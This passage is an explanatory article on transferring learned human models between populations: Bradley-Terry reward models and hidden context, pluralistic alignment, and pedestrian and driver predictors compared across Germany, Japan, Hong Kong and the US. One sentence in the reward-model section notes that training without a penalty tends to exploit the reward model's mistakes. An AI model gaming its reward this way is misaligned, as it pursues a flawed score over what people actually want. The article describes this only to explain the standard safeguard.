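# How learned models of human behaviour and preferences transfer between populations

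## What is a learned model of people, and when does it fail to transfer?

A learned human model is a statistical model that engineers fit to data from people to predict what people will do or which of several options they will prefer. Automated cars use one kind to predict whether a person on the kerb will step into the road. Chatbot developers train with another kind, which predicts which of two answers people would prefer. The data come from particular people, the source population. Engineers then apply the model to a target population, which may live in another country, hold other values, or just be customers who provided no data. How much accuracy the model loses depends on how the two populations differ and on what information it receives about them.

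### A pedestrian predictor and a reward model

A pedestrian predictor uses measurements from the seconds before someone crosses a road to forecast the crossing. *Predicting Pedestrian Crossing Behavior in Germany and Japan* (Zhang, Sprenger and colleagues, 2024) uses 14 such measurements, including how long the person had waited, how fast they walked and how large a gap in the traffic they had already let pass. On a road without a zebra crossing, the model predicts how many seconds long a gap between cars must be for the person to accept it. A prediction of six seconds means that the person will stay on the kerb while the gaps are only four seconds long. Recordings show which gap each person took, so the model can be fitted to reduce the average difference between the predicted and actual gaps.

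No recording shows how good a chatbot's answer is. Developers therefore ask annotators, people whose choices become training data, to pick from a small set of candidate responses to the same prompt. Picking is often much easier than writing an ideal answer from scratch, as Liu, Shi and Sun point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey of the statistics behind these methods. A reward model turns the picks into a score r for each answer. The usual link between scores and picks is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

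P(annotator prefers answer 1 to answer 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r1 − r2)))

Two options with equal scores each have a probability of 0.5 of being picked. A one-point lead raises an option's probability to 0.73, and a three-point lead raises it to 0.95. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten to every score would not change it. Developers fit the model by searching for the scores that make the recorded picks most probable. In practice, the reward model is a language model changed to output a single number instead of predicting the next word.

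During training, the language model answers prompts and the reward model scores each answer. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more probable. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point, because training without the penalty tends to produce answers that exploit the reward model's mistakes.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) does not use a separate reward model. It keeps the Bradley-Terry formula and its assumptions, but replaces each answer's score with a scaled logarithm of how many times more likely the new language model is than the old one to write that answer.

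The formula has a term for each answer but none for the person choosing between them. Liu and colleagues note that it treats all annotators as if they shared one preference mechanism, and that when they don't, the resulting chatbot can be a poor fit for the population it was meant to serve.

### One score for two groups

Suppose members of group A prefer answer 1 with probability 0.9, and members of group B with probability 0.2. A developer hires annotators, 70% from A and 30% from B, and trains one reward model on all their choices together, which is called pooled training. The pooled rate for answer 1 is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. Inverting the formula gives a fitted score difference of ln(0.69/0.31), or about 0.80. The model therefore scores answer 1 higher, although members of B prefer the other answer with probability 0.8.

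If 70% of the chatbot's users are from B, the rate for answer 1 across all users is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41, and the majority choice reverses.

| Who chooses | Share preferring answer 1 | Score difference, r1 − r2 | Answer the model backs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A alone | 0.90 | 2.20 | 1 |
| Group B alone | 0.20 | −1.39 | 2 |
| Annotators, 70% from A | 0.69 | 0.80 | 1 |
| Users, 70% from B | 0.41 | −0.36 | 2 |

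The fitting worked correctly. The correct number for these annotators is 0.69, and hiring ten times as many in the same proportions would only make the estimate more precise.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for information, such as the missing group label, that affects people's choices but isn't given to the reward model. They also proved that when hidden context is present, and there are many possible answers and unlimited comparisons of randomly drawn pairs, the scores fitted by Bradley-Terry training rank the answers by Borda count, a well-known voting rule. An answer's Borda count is the probability that it beats another answer, averaged over all the alternatives and the whole mix of annotators.

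A vote count does not measure how much each voter has at stake. Their example is a chatbot that helps high-school students with college admissions. Most of the customers are well off and would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students from low-income families, so after training the chatbot mentions the grant less often. The majority gains slightly, while the poorer students lose advice they need to work out how to afford college. A method that averaged how useful each answer is to each student could favour mentioning the grant, because a large loss for a few students can outweigh a small gain for many.

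### Situation shift and behaviour shift

Populations can differ in the situations they face and in what they do in the same situation. In this section, X is the information the model receives, and Y is what the person does or prefers.

In a situation shift, which statisticians call covariate shift, the mix of X changes. For example, a pedestrian model trained in a city where nearly every crossing has traffic lights will be given unfamiliar scenes in a city where people have to cross between moving cars. Chatbot users in different populations also ask different questions. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues had 1,500 people from 75 countries talk to language models and rate the answers. Americans asked about abortion more often than participants from any other region.

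A behaviour shift is a change in Y for the same X. Zhang, Sprenger and colleagues had data on people in Saarbrücken and Tokyo who crossed the same virtual street wearing the same kind of headset. After waiting five seconds, participants accepted an average gap in traffic of 5.9 seconds in Germany and 6.1 in Japan. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) imagine two groups of chatbot users who both type "I'm struggling with a loss". One group wants an answer that affirms their faith, and the other wants a secular one. The model cannot work out from the prompt alone which answer to give.

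Real data usually contain both shifts at once, which makes them easy to confuse. Kirk and colleagues give the example of men asking more questions about aliens, a topic the model happens to handle poorly. The men's low ratings would look like a difference in taste, but the topic would be the cause. One way to avoid this mistake is to hold the question fixed. Their data included a cluster of near-identical prompts asking "Does God exist?", from seven religious and seven irreligious participants. From such clusters, they concluded that people's preferences still differ when the question is the same. Fourteen people is a small group, but comparing people who asked the same question is the right way to separate the two shifts.

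The remedy depends on why the model fails to transfer. In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) trained a model on census data from West Virginia to predict from demographic details whether a person has a job. It was right 70% of the time in West Virginia and 61% of the time in Maryland. If Maryland only has more people of the kinds that were already hard to predict, the developer can reweight the West Virginia data to resemble Maryland and refit the model. If Maryland has kinds of people who are rare in West Virginia, surveying them may be enough. But if people with the same demographic details have different chances of having a job in the two states, the West Virginia data may be no guide to Maryland, and the developer has to collect new data there or find an additional input that accounts for the difference.

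The harder case, a shift in Y given X, is more common in some kinds of data than in others. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) contrasts image recognition with tables of facts about people. In image recognition, careful labellers agree about what a picture shows, and most shifts are in X. In the tables, unrecorded variables make shifts in Y given X common. Preference data look more like the tables, because the prompt seldom includes facts such as the annotator's faith or income.

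Whether a change counts as a behaviour shift or a situation shift also depends on the model's inputs. In the two-group example, going from 70% A to 70% B is a behaviour shift for the reward model, because the prompt and the two answers stay the same while the rate drops from 0.69 to 0.41. Yet nobody in either group changed their mind. If the model also takes group membership as an input, the same move becomes a situation shift, and a harmless one, since the model would have learned the two groups' rates, 0.9 and 0.2, separately. On the virtual street, participants in Tokyo waited longer before crossing than those in Saarbrücken (a median of 12.7 seconds, against 9.52). An onlooker would call that a difference in behaviour, but it is a difference in situation for a predictor that takes waiting time as an input.

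### The transfer gap

Some populations are harder to predict than others, whichever population a model was trained on. Subtracting a model's score on a new population from its score on the original one can therefore badly misstate the loss from transfer. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of real-world test cases for models used outside their training conditions, gives the example of a program that learns to count wheat heads in photographs of European fields and then does worse on North American ones. Perhaps the plants look different there. But if they also grow more densely, the heads are harder to tell apart, and a program trained in North America would make more mistakes there too. The full drop would then overstate the loss caused by training on European fields.

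The transfer gap is the error of an imported model, trained on another population, minus the error of a local model of the same type, trained on the target population. Both models are tested on the same data from the target population, so only their training data differs.

Without a local model for comparison, a transfer loss can look like a gain. The German neural network of Zhang, Sprenger and colleagues mispredicted the accepted gap by an average of 1.075 seconds in Germany and 1.054 seconds in Japan. A network trained in Japan was off by 1.044 seconds on Japanese data. The transfer gap is therefore a loss of about a hundredth of a second, and the German network seemed to improve only because the Japanese participants were easier to predict.

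In the two-group example, a model errs whenever a person prefers the answer it ranks lower. For members of B, the imported model errs 80% of the time. A local model would rank answer 2 higher and still err 20% of the time, because B's members do not all agree, so the transfer gap is 60 percentage points. For the mixed users, 70% of whom are from B, the imported model errs 59% of the time and the local model 41%, a gap of 18 points.

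A fair comparison needs a local model trained on about as much data from the target population as the imported model had from its own, and a developer with that much data would have little reason to import a model. *WILDS* could not make this comparison for any of its datasets. Where possible, it instead used a model trained on a mixture of source and target data and tested on the target alone. Such a model has to fit two populations at once, so it may do worse than a true local model, which would make the measured gap too small. The employment example has no local model, because in the scenario that Cai and colleagues describe there are enough Maryland records to test a model but too few to train one. Its nine-point drop is the difference between the imported model's results on two states' test sets, and some of it could simply mean that employment is harder to predict in Maryland.

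### Which answer, and whose?

Some people would be dissatisfied even if the transfer gap were zero. The local model for the mixed users ranks answer 2 highest, but nine in ten members of A reject that answer. No single ranking can suit both groups. Pluralistic alignment addresses this problem by training AI systems to serve people whose values differ. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three forms of it.

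- Overton pluralism: the model presents the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the "Overton window", the span of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time.
- Steerable pluralism: the model answers faithfully from one perspective when someone specifies it.
- Distributional pluralism: the model gives each answer as often as a stated population would.

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) applies all three to the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. An Overton answer would present the case for each of three positions: broad expansion, expansion with exemptions, and keeping present access. A steerable model told to put people with limited mobility first would apply that priority throughout its answer. If residents split 50, 30 and 20% over the three positions, a distributional model would express each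 position in those proportions.

Sorensen and colleagues warn of a different risk in each form. The first can create false balance. The second can produce stereotypes when the perspective is as broad as a whole demographic group. The third can repeat harmful opinions as often as people hold them, and it also requires someone to specify which population the model should match. In the two-group example, a model that matched the annotators would give answer 1 in 69% of cases, although 41% of users want it.

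Defining the population too broadly can completely hide a model's errors. Wu and Bodhwani construct a case with two groups of equal size, where people in one group choose an option with probability 0.8 and people in the other with probability 0.2, and the model swaps the two probabilities. Its overall prediction of 50% is correct, but its prediction for each group is off by 60 percentage points.

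Country is one of these broad labels. When Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed nationally representative samples in five countries about the values they liked in chatbot answers, each country had a substantial share of people with every combination of traditional or secular values and a concern for security or self-expression. Languages and religions also cross borders. *CultureMINE* (Chakraborty, Caplan and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than 375 papers on culture and language technology and found that dataset builders rely more on coarse proxies than on social scientists' frameworks for describing culture.

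Most studies of transfer still compare countries, because country is what they recorded. Sometimes even that label is too broad. In the pedestrian data, "Germany" and "Japan" refer to 60 people who came to a laboratory in Saarbrücken and 60 who came to one in Tokyo.

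## Does a pedestrian model trained in Germany work in Japan?

It depends on what the model predicts. Zhang and colleagues tested three kinds of forecast on people in Saarbrücken and Tokyo. A neural network trained on the German data predicts the gap in traffic that a person in Tokyo will accept almost as well as one trained on the Japanese data. It makes about three more mistakes per hundred when it predicts who will use a zebra crossing. Its error is about 40% larger when it predicts the path someone will walk.

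### One street, two cities

Sprenger, Hell and colleagues (2023) built the virtual street and collected the data for *Cross-Cultural Behavior Analysis of Street-Crossing Pedestrians in Japan and Germany*. Participants could walk or run freely in a space of nine metres by eight. The street had one lane in each direction, and cars drove along it at 30 km/h with random gaps of 2.5 to 8.5 seconds between them. Japan drives on the left, so the researchers mirrored the street for Tokyo. They also translated the on-screen text and changed the faces and body sizes of the virtual pedestrians. The rest of the scene stayed the same, so most of the difference between the two datasets comes from the people.

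Each of the 120 participants did 60 trials. In 15, they crossed alone with no crossing facility. Another 15 had a zebra crossing 6.25 metres from the starting point, which participants could use or ignore. Cars stopped only for people near the zebra crossing. In the other 30 trials, virtual companions crossed too, stepping out into either a safe gap in traffic of 6.5 seconds or a risky one of 4 seconds.

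People in Tokyo were more cautious than people in Saarbrücken by most measures. They waited longer, turned down larger gaps (4.8 seconds on average, against 4.1) and walked a little faster once they started crossing. But the gaps they accepted were only slightly larger, at 6.11 seconds on average against 5.94, and people within each city differed by much more than that. If participants' average accepted gaps follow a bell curve in each city, a random participant from Tokyo would have a larger average than a random participant from Saarbrücken only 61% of the time.

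Sprenger and colleagues had expected people in Tokyo to use the zebra crossing more often than people in Saarbrücken, but found no significant difference. The two groups did cross differently. In Tokyo, 16 people always used the zebra crossing and 12 never did, while in Saarbrücken seven always did and seven never did. Many people in Saarbrücken drifted towards the zebra crossing and cut the corner. People in Tokyo tended either to use it properly or to walk straight across the road without heading towards it, even when waiting for a gap took longer than the detour.

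The evidence on companions is less clear, because two analyses of the same experiment disagree. Zhang and colleagues found that risky companions lowered the median accepted gap in Saarbrücken from 6.5 to 5.5 seconds but left the median in Tokyo at 6.5. Sprenger and colleagues found that careful companions made people more careful but risky ones did not make them bolder, and they found no difference between the countries. Sprenger and colleagues tested for a country difference directly, whereas Zhang and colleagues tested each country separately. In Tokyo, the shortest quarter of accepted gaps did shift with risky companions, from 5.5 seconds or less to 4.5 or less. It would be premature to design a car on the assumption that risky companions influence Germans but not Japanese people.

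### What the move costs

Zhang and colleagues trained several types of model on each country's data. The most important are small neural networks and random forests, which combine the outputs of many decision trees. For the path forecast, the error is the average distance between the person's predicted and actual positions. The models receive no earlier positions, so they predict the whole route from the same 14 measurements as the other forecasts.

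The researchers also split the data into training and test sets in two ways, and the choice affects the comparison. In a trial split, they held out random trials, so the local model was trained on other crossings by the people it was tested on, an advantage the imported model could not have. In a participant split, which is closer to the situation of a car in traffic, they held out all the trials of some participants, so neither model was trained on anyone in the test set.

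Here are the neural networks' errors under both splits, with the local model's first and the imported model's second. The transfer gap is the difference between the two errors.

| Forecast and test country | Trial split | Transfer gap | Participant split | Transfer gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted gap, Japan (s) | 1.044, 1.054 | +0.010 | 1.032, 1.069 | +0.037 |
| Accepted gap, Germany (s) | 1.075, 1.086 | +0.011 | 1.132, 1.097 | −0.035 |
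| Zebra use, Japan (% wrong) | 5.74, 9.13 | +3.39 | 5.51, 8.33 | +2.82 |
| Zebra use, Germany (% wrong) | 5.73, 8.83 | +3.10 | 6.33, 8.68 | +2.35 |
| Path, Japan (m) | 0.673, 0.950 | +0.277 | 0.837, 1.207 | +0.370 |
| Path, Germany (m) | 0.688, 0.711 | +0.023 | 0.739, 0.735 | −0.004 |

The German model's forecast of accepted gaps loses little accuracy in Tokyo, even though people there accept larger gaps. A small constant bias would explain this. If the bias shortens every prediction by 0.17 seconds, predictions that would have been too long get better, those that would have been too short get worse, and the two effects nearly cancel. With bell-shaped errors that average 1.044 seconds in size, this bias raises the average by only 0.009 seconds, which is about the loss in the table's first row.

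The models also capture rather little of the variation between individuals. The middle half of the gaps that people in Saarbrücken accepted spanned 3.0 seconds, but the middle half of the forest's predictions spanned only 0.7 seconds and the network's 1.5. A model that predicts close to the average for everyone reflects few local habits that could cause errors in another country.

A bias this small can still matter for safety because it is always in the same direction. A car using the Tokyo model in Saarbrücken would expect pedestrians to wait for slightly longer gaps than they do, which is the more dangerous mistake. At 30 km/h, a car travels about 1.4 metres in 0.17 seconds.

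For zebra crossings, the network loses three percentage points of accuracy, so it is wrong about one person in 11 instead of one in 17. The random forest loses nearly nine points, with an accuracy in Japan of 91.55% when trained there and 82.66% when trained in Germany. In the other direction, from Japan to Germany, it loses less than one point. The forest's accuracy and its F1 score, which ignores correct predictions that someone won't use the crossing, together imply that most of the extra mistakes are predictions that people will use the zebra crossing when they actually cross elsewhere. Waiting time is probably part of the reason. It is among the forest's most important inputs, and each decision tree splits it at fixed thresholds. People in Tokyo waited longer whether or not they used the zebra crossing, so thresholds learned in Saarbrücken would fall in the wrong place.

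The German network also forecast paths poorly for people in Tokyo who crossed directly. Its error was 1.378 metres, about double the local network's 0.683, on a street less than five metres wide. For people who used the zebra crossing, it was almost as accurate as the local network (0.634 metres of error against 0.626). This fits the way Sprenger and colleagues' five groups of routes were distributed between the cities. The group in which people waited a long time and then walked straight across contained 116 trials from Tokyo and only 32 from Saarbrücken, so the German network had few such crossings to learn from. The Tokyo network predicted the paths of Germans who crossed directly better than the local network did, and the overall loss from using it in Germany was about 3%.

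Both types of model show a clear loss in Tokyo under both splits, but the exact size of the loss is uncertain. The German network's path error there was 0.950 metres under one split and 1.207 under the other. Neither version was trained on anyone from Tokyo, and they differed only in which German trials they learned from, with the participant split providing 48 people instead of 60. The difference between the two errors is nearly as large as the smaller of the two transfer gaps. The forest's errors were much steadier, at 1.007 and 1.010 metres.

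### Waiting for the first step

The loss shrank a great deal when Zhang and colleagues added five measurements from the moment the person entered the road: the distance and speed of the car in each lane, and the person's distance from the zebra crossing. With these, the local random forest had a path error of 0.423 metres in Japan, and the imported one 0.460. Under the participant split, the errors were 0.465 and 0.468, a gap of three millimetres.

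The pedestrian's distance from the zebra crossing presumably contributes most to the model's predictions. Someone who steps into the road six metres from the crossing has already shown which kind of route they are taking, so the model no longer has to infer this from habits that differ between the cities.

The better forecast is available only once the person is already in the road, and at the walking speeds in the experiment, crossing the whole street takes just over three seconds. To slow down gently, a car has to rely on the earlier forecast, which transfers badly.

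### When the imported model wins

One row of the table looks wrong. Under the participant split, the Tokyo network had a smaller error than the German network (1.097 seconds against 1.132) when predicting the gaps that Germans accept.

The German network was more likely a poor baseline, since it would be strange if data from Tokyo described people in Saarbrücken better than local data did. People in Saarbrücken varied more in the gaps they accepted, and 48 of them may be too few to learn from. The German network's error also rose from 1.075 to 1.132 seconds when it was tested on people who weren't in its training data. That increase is five times the difference between the German and Japanese networks in the trial split, so for this forecast, training on the same people mattered more than training on people from the same country. The Japanese network's apparent advantage could also be due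 to chance, since the study reports no margins of error.

*Beyond Features* (2025) provides a larger example, comparing models that predict the movements of road users in general, not just pedestrians. A model trained around Stuttgart beat a model trained in Sunnyvale, California, on Sunnyvale's own test data. The Sunnyvale dataset was smaller and less diverse, and was inadequate for training that type of model well. A transfer gap of zero or less can therefore mean either that the two populations behave alike or that the local model had too little data. Training on data from both places gave the best results on both the Stuttgart and Sunnyvale test sets.

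### Pooling, country labels and clusters

Zhang and colleagues compared four ways to use data from both countries: a separate model for each country, one model trained on all the data, one model trained on all the data with the country as an extra input, and models that used clusters of similar behaviour. They tested each model on people who were not in its training data.

Clustering starts with every trial in its own group and repeatedly merges the most similar groups until a chosen number remains. The algorithm does not use the country each trial came from. For accepted gaps and zebra use, the researchers grouped trials by their inputs. For paths, they grouped the training trials by the route people took, then trained a classifier to predict a new person's group before they crossed, and the path model used that prediction.

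| Errors in Germany, Japan | Accepted gap (s), network | Zebra use (% wrong), network | Path (m), forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models | 1.132, 1.032 | 6.33, 5.51 | 0.726, 0.847 |
| Pooled training | 1.080, 1.049 | 4.69, 4.84 | 0.656, 0.798 |
| Pooled, with country as an input | 1.103, 1.049 | 6.08, 5.74 | 0.658, 0.798 |
| Three clusters for paths, input clusters otherwise | 1.067, 1.043 | 5.97, 4.39 | 0.633, 0.657 |

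Pooled models have lower error than separate models in every comparison except the gaps people accept in Tokyo, where their error is slightly higher. Models that use clusters have the lowest average error for accepted gaps and paths, and plain pooling has the lowest for zebra crossing use. The best path forecasts came from a variant that replaced the automatic clusters with a label for whether each person in the training data had used the zebra crossing. Its error in Tokyo was 0.654 metres, compared with 0.847 for a separate model.

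The country label did surprisingly little. It left the forest's path error where it was and made the network worse at predicting zebra use than it had been with plain pooling. (It did help the network with paths, where the average error fell from 0.751 to 0.720 metres.)

Country doesn't describe very well how someone crosses a road. Sprenger and colleagues' five route groups all contained people from both countries. Guessing the country of each trial from its route group would be right 64% of the time, compared with 51% for always guessing Japan. Because the groups are mixed, country is also a weak guide to route, which is the information the path model needs. A German who walks straight across has more in common with a Japanese person who does the same than with a German who drifts towards the zebra crossing. Clustering puts the two who walk straight across in the same group, whereas separate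 national models would split them up.

Pooling also has the advantage of doubling the data. Each separate model learned from about 48 people and each pooled model from about 96. Zhang and colleagues did not train a pooled model on 48 people, half from each country, so we can't tell from their results how much of the gain came from including both countries and how much from including more people. This hardly matters to a developer who already has both datasets, but it is the main question for one deciding whether to pay for recordings in Japan or for more recordings in Germany.

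### From the virtual street to real ones

The experiment probably understates how much the two countries differ. Each country had 3,600 trials, and data cleaning left 3,547 from Germany and 3,398 from Japan. All the removed Japanese trials came from scenes without a zebra crossing. Sprenger and colleagues report that 23 people in Tokyo failed to cross within the 60 seconds allowed, against one in Saarbrücken. A trial in which nobody crosses has no accepted gap to predict, so the cleaning may well have removed some of the most cautious behaviour in the study.

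The virtual street's traffic also limited the comparison, because its longest gap was 8.5 seconds. Field studies that Sprenger and colleagues cite had found that pedestrians accepted gaps of about 16 seconds in Japan and 5 to 6 in Germany. Those studies used different streets and methods, so they may exaggerate the difference, but the virtual street could not have reproduced it.

The two groups also differed in age and background. The Saarbrücken participants came from the local university and averaged 25 years of age. The Tokyo participants, whom a recruiting company found among the general public, averaged 36. Zhang and colleagues repeated their analysis of accepted gaps with participants in the same age range and got similar results, which they took as a sign that culture was responsible. This check addresses age, but not the difference between students and the general public.

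The virtual drivers also behaved identically in both cities, unlike real drivers. *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026) separately tests a change in how readily drivers yield, running its simulated pedestrian under the new norms before and after further training. Mirroring the street removed another difference that a predictor would encounter outside the laboratory. According to *ACME* (2026), a collection of pedestrian and robot recordings from five countries, people in Germany tend to keep to the right of a walkway and people in Japan to the left.

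National differences seem to be larger at traffic lights. In *Decision-making processes underlying pedestrian behaviours at signalised crossings* (2018), Pelé, Deneubourg and Sueur simulated French and Japanese pedestrians waiting at a signal. The sites had similar numbers of people waiting, but the simulation needed a separate rule for each country about when people start to cross. On a red light, the Japanese pedestrians waited until the vehicle light turned orange. A French model without that rule would predict that Japanese pedestrians step out earlier than they do.

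Models lose much more performance in tests on real video than on the virtual street, but the video tests can't show how much of the loss is due to the people. In *Assessing Cross-dataset Generalization of Pedestrian Crossing Predictors*, Gesnouin, Pechberti and colleagues (2022) tested 11 models that predict from dashcam footage whether someone will cross. They swapped the training data between two video collections, JAAD and PIE, and kept the test data fixed. All the models got considerably worse, and some did worse than random guessing. However, a model can do worse on such footage even if people in both places behave identically, because the collections differ in lighting, in how large pedestrians appear and in which pedestrians they include. In PIE, 28% of the pedestrians cross, compared with 19% in the full version of JAAD.

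The same problem affects *Pedestrian Intention and Trajectory Prediction in Unstructured Traffic Using IDD-PeD* (Bokkasam, Gangisetty and colleagues, 2025), a comparison with Indian traffic. It scores models by the probability that they rank a random person who crosses above a random person who doesn't. The best model on the Indian data scored 0.71 there, against 0.86 on PIE and 0.79 on JAAD. The study doesn't compare imported and local models on the Indian test set, so it gives no transfer gap. Some of the drop comes from conditions that would make prediction harder for any model, such as darkness. The same model scored 0.74 by day and 0.65 at night.

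Researchers have only begun to properly test pooled training on real footage. *TrajFusionNet+* (2026) proposes training on PIE and JAAD together and testing on each separately. Its developers knew of no earlier work on crossing prediction that had done this.

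## Does a driver model trained in one country work in another?

Driver models mostly transfer between countries on motorways. A model that predicts lane changes loses about four percentage points of accuracy when it is moved between Germany and Hong Kong. For models that predict the paths of vehicles in and around towns, the results range from no loss at all to an error two and a half times as large. Much of that range probably has little to do with national driving habits. The pedestrians in Saarbrücken and Tokyo crossed the same virtual street, but recordings of drivers in different countries also capture differences in roads, rules and traffic jams.

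### Lane changes in Germany and Hong Kong

De Cristofaro, Lex and colleagues (2025), in *Lane Change Intention Prediction of two distinct Populations*, trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, to predict whether a car on a motorway will move left, move right or keep its lane in the next four seconds. The model receives one second of data on the car's position on the road and its distances from up to eight surrounding vehicles. Half of the examples show drivers keeping their lane, so a model that always predicted this would be right 50% of the time.

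The data come from drones that filmed seven stretches of road in Germany and five in Hong Kong. One company recorded both datasets, so differences in sensors should matter little. The researchers also removed some differences between the roads. They mirrored the Hong Kong data, because people there drive on the left, and excluded bends with a radius of less than about a kilometre. They made no predictions for vehicles on slip roads.

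The table gives the percentage of correct predictions. In the last two rows, both training and testing used only cars travelling at 20 to 30 metres per second.

| Training data | Tested in Germany | Tested in Hong Kong |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 85.44 | 71.94 |
| Hong Kong | 81.96 | 75.63 |
| Both | 86.29 | 75.95 |
| Germany, 20–30 m/s | 86.84 | 71.58 |
| Hong Kong, 20–30 m/s | 79.47 | 72.37 |

In their abstract, De Cristofaro and colleagues compare a German-trained model's scores in Germany (85.44%) and Hong Kong (71.94%). Only 3.7 points of this 13.5-point drop are a transfer gap, because a model trained in Hong Kong scores just 75.63% there. The other 9.8 points arise because Hong Kong is harder for this type of model to predict. In Germany, the Hong Kong model scores 3.5 points below the German one, but still higher than it does in Hong Kong.

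De Cristofaro and colleagues suggest two reasons why Hong Kong is difficult. Drivers there may be less predictable, or the network may suit Germany better because the researchers had chosen its settings using other German data. If the settings are the cause, a network tuned for Hong Kong would score higher there, making the true transfer gap larger than 3.7 points.

The study gives no margins of error. All six accuracies in the main experiment equal a whole number divided by 948, so each test set probably contained 948 examples. If so, the gap is 35 examples in Hong Kong and 33 in Germany. Two gaps of that size are unlikely to be chance, but either could easily be a percentage point or two too high or too low. The local models may also have had an unfair advantage. De Cristofaro and colleagues used 80% of the examples for training and 20% for testing, and describe no step to keep the roads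 separate, so the local models were probably trained and tested on the same stretches of motorway.

German traffic was faster, which might have explained the gap, so De Cristofaro and colleagues repeated the experiment with cars travelling at 20 to 30 metres per second (72 to 108 km/h), a range common in both places. The gap shrank to 0.8 points in Hong Kong and grew to 7.4 in Germany. They concluded that speed was not the cause. The average of the two gaps supports this, since it rose from 3.6 points to 4.1. The change in each place is much weaker evidence, because the accuracies are consistent with test sets of only 380 examples, and the remaining gap in Hong Kong would then be three examples.

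The pooled model was slightly better than the local model in each place, by eight examples in Germany and three in Hong Kong. This is the most useful result for a car manufacturer, because a car with a pooled model would not have to switch models at a border. The abstract gives 86.84% as the result of training on both datasets, but that is the German model's score in the speed-limited experiment.

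De Cristofaro and colleagues leave open whether the gap comes from how people drive or from where they were driving.

### Different drivers or different roads?

A driver model's results can vary widely between roads in the same country. *NOVA* (2026) fits readable formulas for lane changes to recordings from two American freeways, I-80 and US-101. The formulas from I-80 identified 86.7% of the moves to the right on US-101, but those from US-101 identified only 49.2% of the moves to the right on I-80. Averaged over moves to the left, moves to the right and staying in lane, the I-80 formulas scored 74.2% and the US-101 formulas 66.9%. *NOVA* attributes the asymmetry to the layout of the lanes. These figures don't show how much accuracy is lost by moving to another road, because there is no score on the same test drivers for formulas fitted to their own road.

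Cities can also differ. *How vehicles change lanes after encountering crashes* (2026) took two models that predict how drivers steer past an accident and tested them in another city. The error of an existing model rose by 16.7% for forecasts one second ahead and 20.8% for forecasts five seconds ahead. The error of a model designed for the task rose by less than 10%. Neither model was compared with a version trained in the second city, so these figures aren't transfer gaps either.

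A study that moves a driver model to another country has to deal with several changes at once. Westny, Axelsson and colleagues (2026) compared 24 driving datasets in *Unveiling Transferability in Trajectory Prediction via Latent Scene Embeddings*. They list differences in scene layout, behaviour and sensing conditions as reasons why models fail on new data.

*Beyond Features* comes closest to ruling out sensor differences as an explanation. Engineers at Bosch and their university partners drove their own test vehicles in Stuttgart and Sunnyvale and processed both sets of recordings in the same way. Their model predicts six possible paths for each road user over the next six seconds. The table shows how many metres the end of the best predicted path was from the road user's actual position.

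| Training data | Tested in Stuttgart | Tested in Sunnyvale |
|---|---|---|
| Stuttgart | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Sunnyvale | 1.78 | 0.71 |
| Both | 0.71 | 0.58 |

The transfer gap is zero in Sunnyvale and more than a metre in Stuttgart. If Germans and Americans reacted differently to the same scenes, both models would normally lose accuracy abroad. Only the Sunnyvale model did, which suggests that its training data lacked something. The Sunnyvale set was smaller and had a larger share of highway driving, while the Stuttgart recordings were better balanced between town and country. The gap therefore looks more like a situation shift than a behaviour shift.

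The same network did badly when trained on Argoverse 2, a collection of 250,000 scenes from six American cities. On the combined Stuttgart and Sunnyvale test set, its best guess was off by 1.37 metres, compared with 0.69 for a model trained on the Bosch recordings. A model needs examples of roundabouts to learn from, even though an American driver would need no new habits to use one correctly. Argoverse 2 contains few, and in one German roundabout the model's predicted paths barely stayed on the road. Vehicles in Argoverse 2 also reach only about 70 km/h, while some in the Bosch data reach 150.

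Further training on the Bosch data reduced the error from 1.37 metres to 0.70. Training from scratch on the same data did at least as well, so pretraining on the 250,000 American scenes had no measurable benefit. *STEP* (2025), which presents a platform for comparing prediction models, reports better transfer to rounD, a set of recordings from German roundabouts. Models trained only on Argoverse 2 were much less accurate there than models trained locally, but further training on a small part of rounD made them about as good, and in some cases better. Pretraining on foreign data seems to help most when local data are scarce.

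The Bosch engineers found no notable improvement when they added speed limits, stop lines and other details to the map inputs, which might have helped the model handle foreign rules. They could not tell whether the network had already inferred these details or was unable to use them.

Selzer and Flohr ran a smaller test with drone recordings from three places in Germany and one junction in San Francisco. In *DeepUrban* (2026), they report that a model trained on all the German data misplaced vehicles in San Francisco by 0.98 metres after four seconds. Adding San Francisco to the training data cut the error to 0.60 metres. The error for pedestrians fell only slightly, from 0.41 to 0.38 metres.

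The new training scenes came from the junction where the model was tested, so the improvement for vehicles could come from learning that junction's lanes and traffic flow rather than American driving style. The junction provided only 211 usable scenes, and a tenth of them served as the test. The choice of German data also mattered. A model trained on a single junction in Munich had an error of 0.80 metres in San Francisco, lower than the model trained on all three German sites. One of the other German sites is a parking area, where people drive irregularly.

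Selzer and Flohr also tested the Munich model on nuScenes, a dataset from the United States and Singapore. Its error for vehicles was 3.05 metres, compared with 3.00 metres for a model trained on nuScenes. A model trained on both datasets had an error of only 1.67 metres, so the local model was far from the best available, and nearly matching it is weak evidence of good transfer.

### Twelve numbers for a driving culture

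In *Cross-cultural Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles Using Data-light Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Shen and colleagues (2025) propose that developers with very little data from a new country keep most of a foreign model and refit a small part of it. They define driving culture as an informal, collective pattern of behaviour among local drivers that goes beyond traffic rules. They trained a model in Germany, then refitted it with 1.33% of their Chinese data and 2.2% of their American data. If those percentages refer to the distances they report for each country, this is about 87 km of driving in China and 111 km in the United States.

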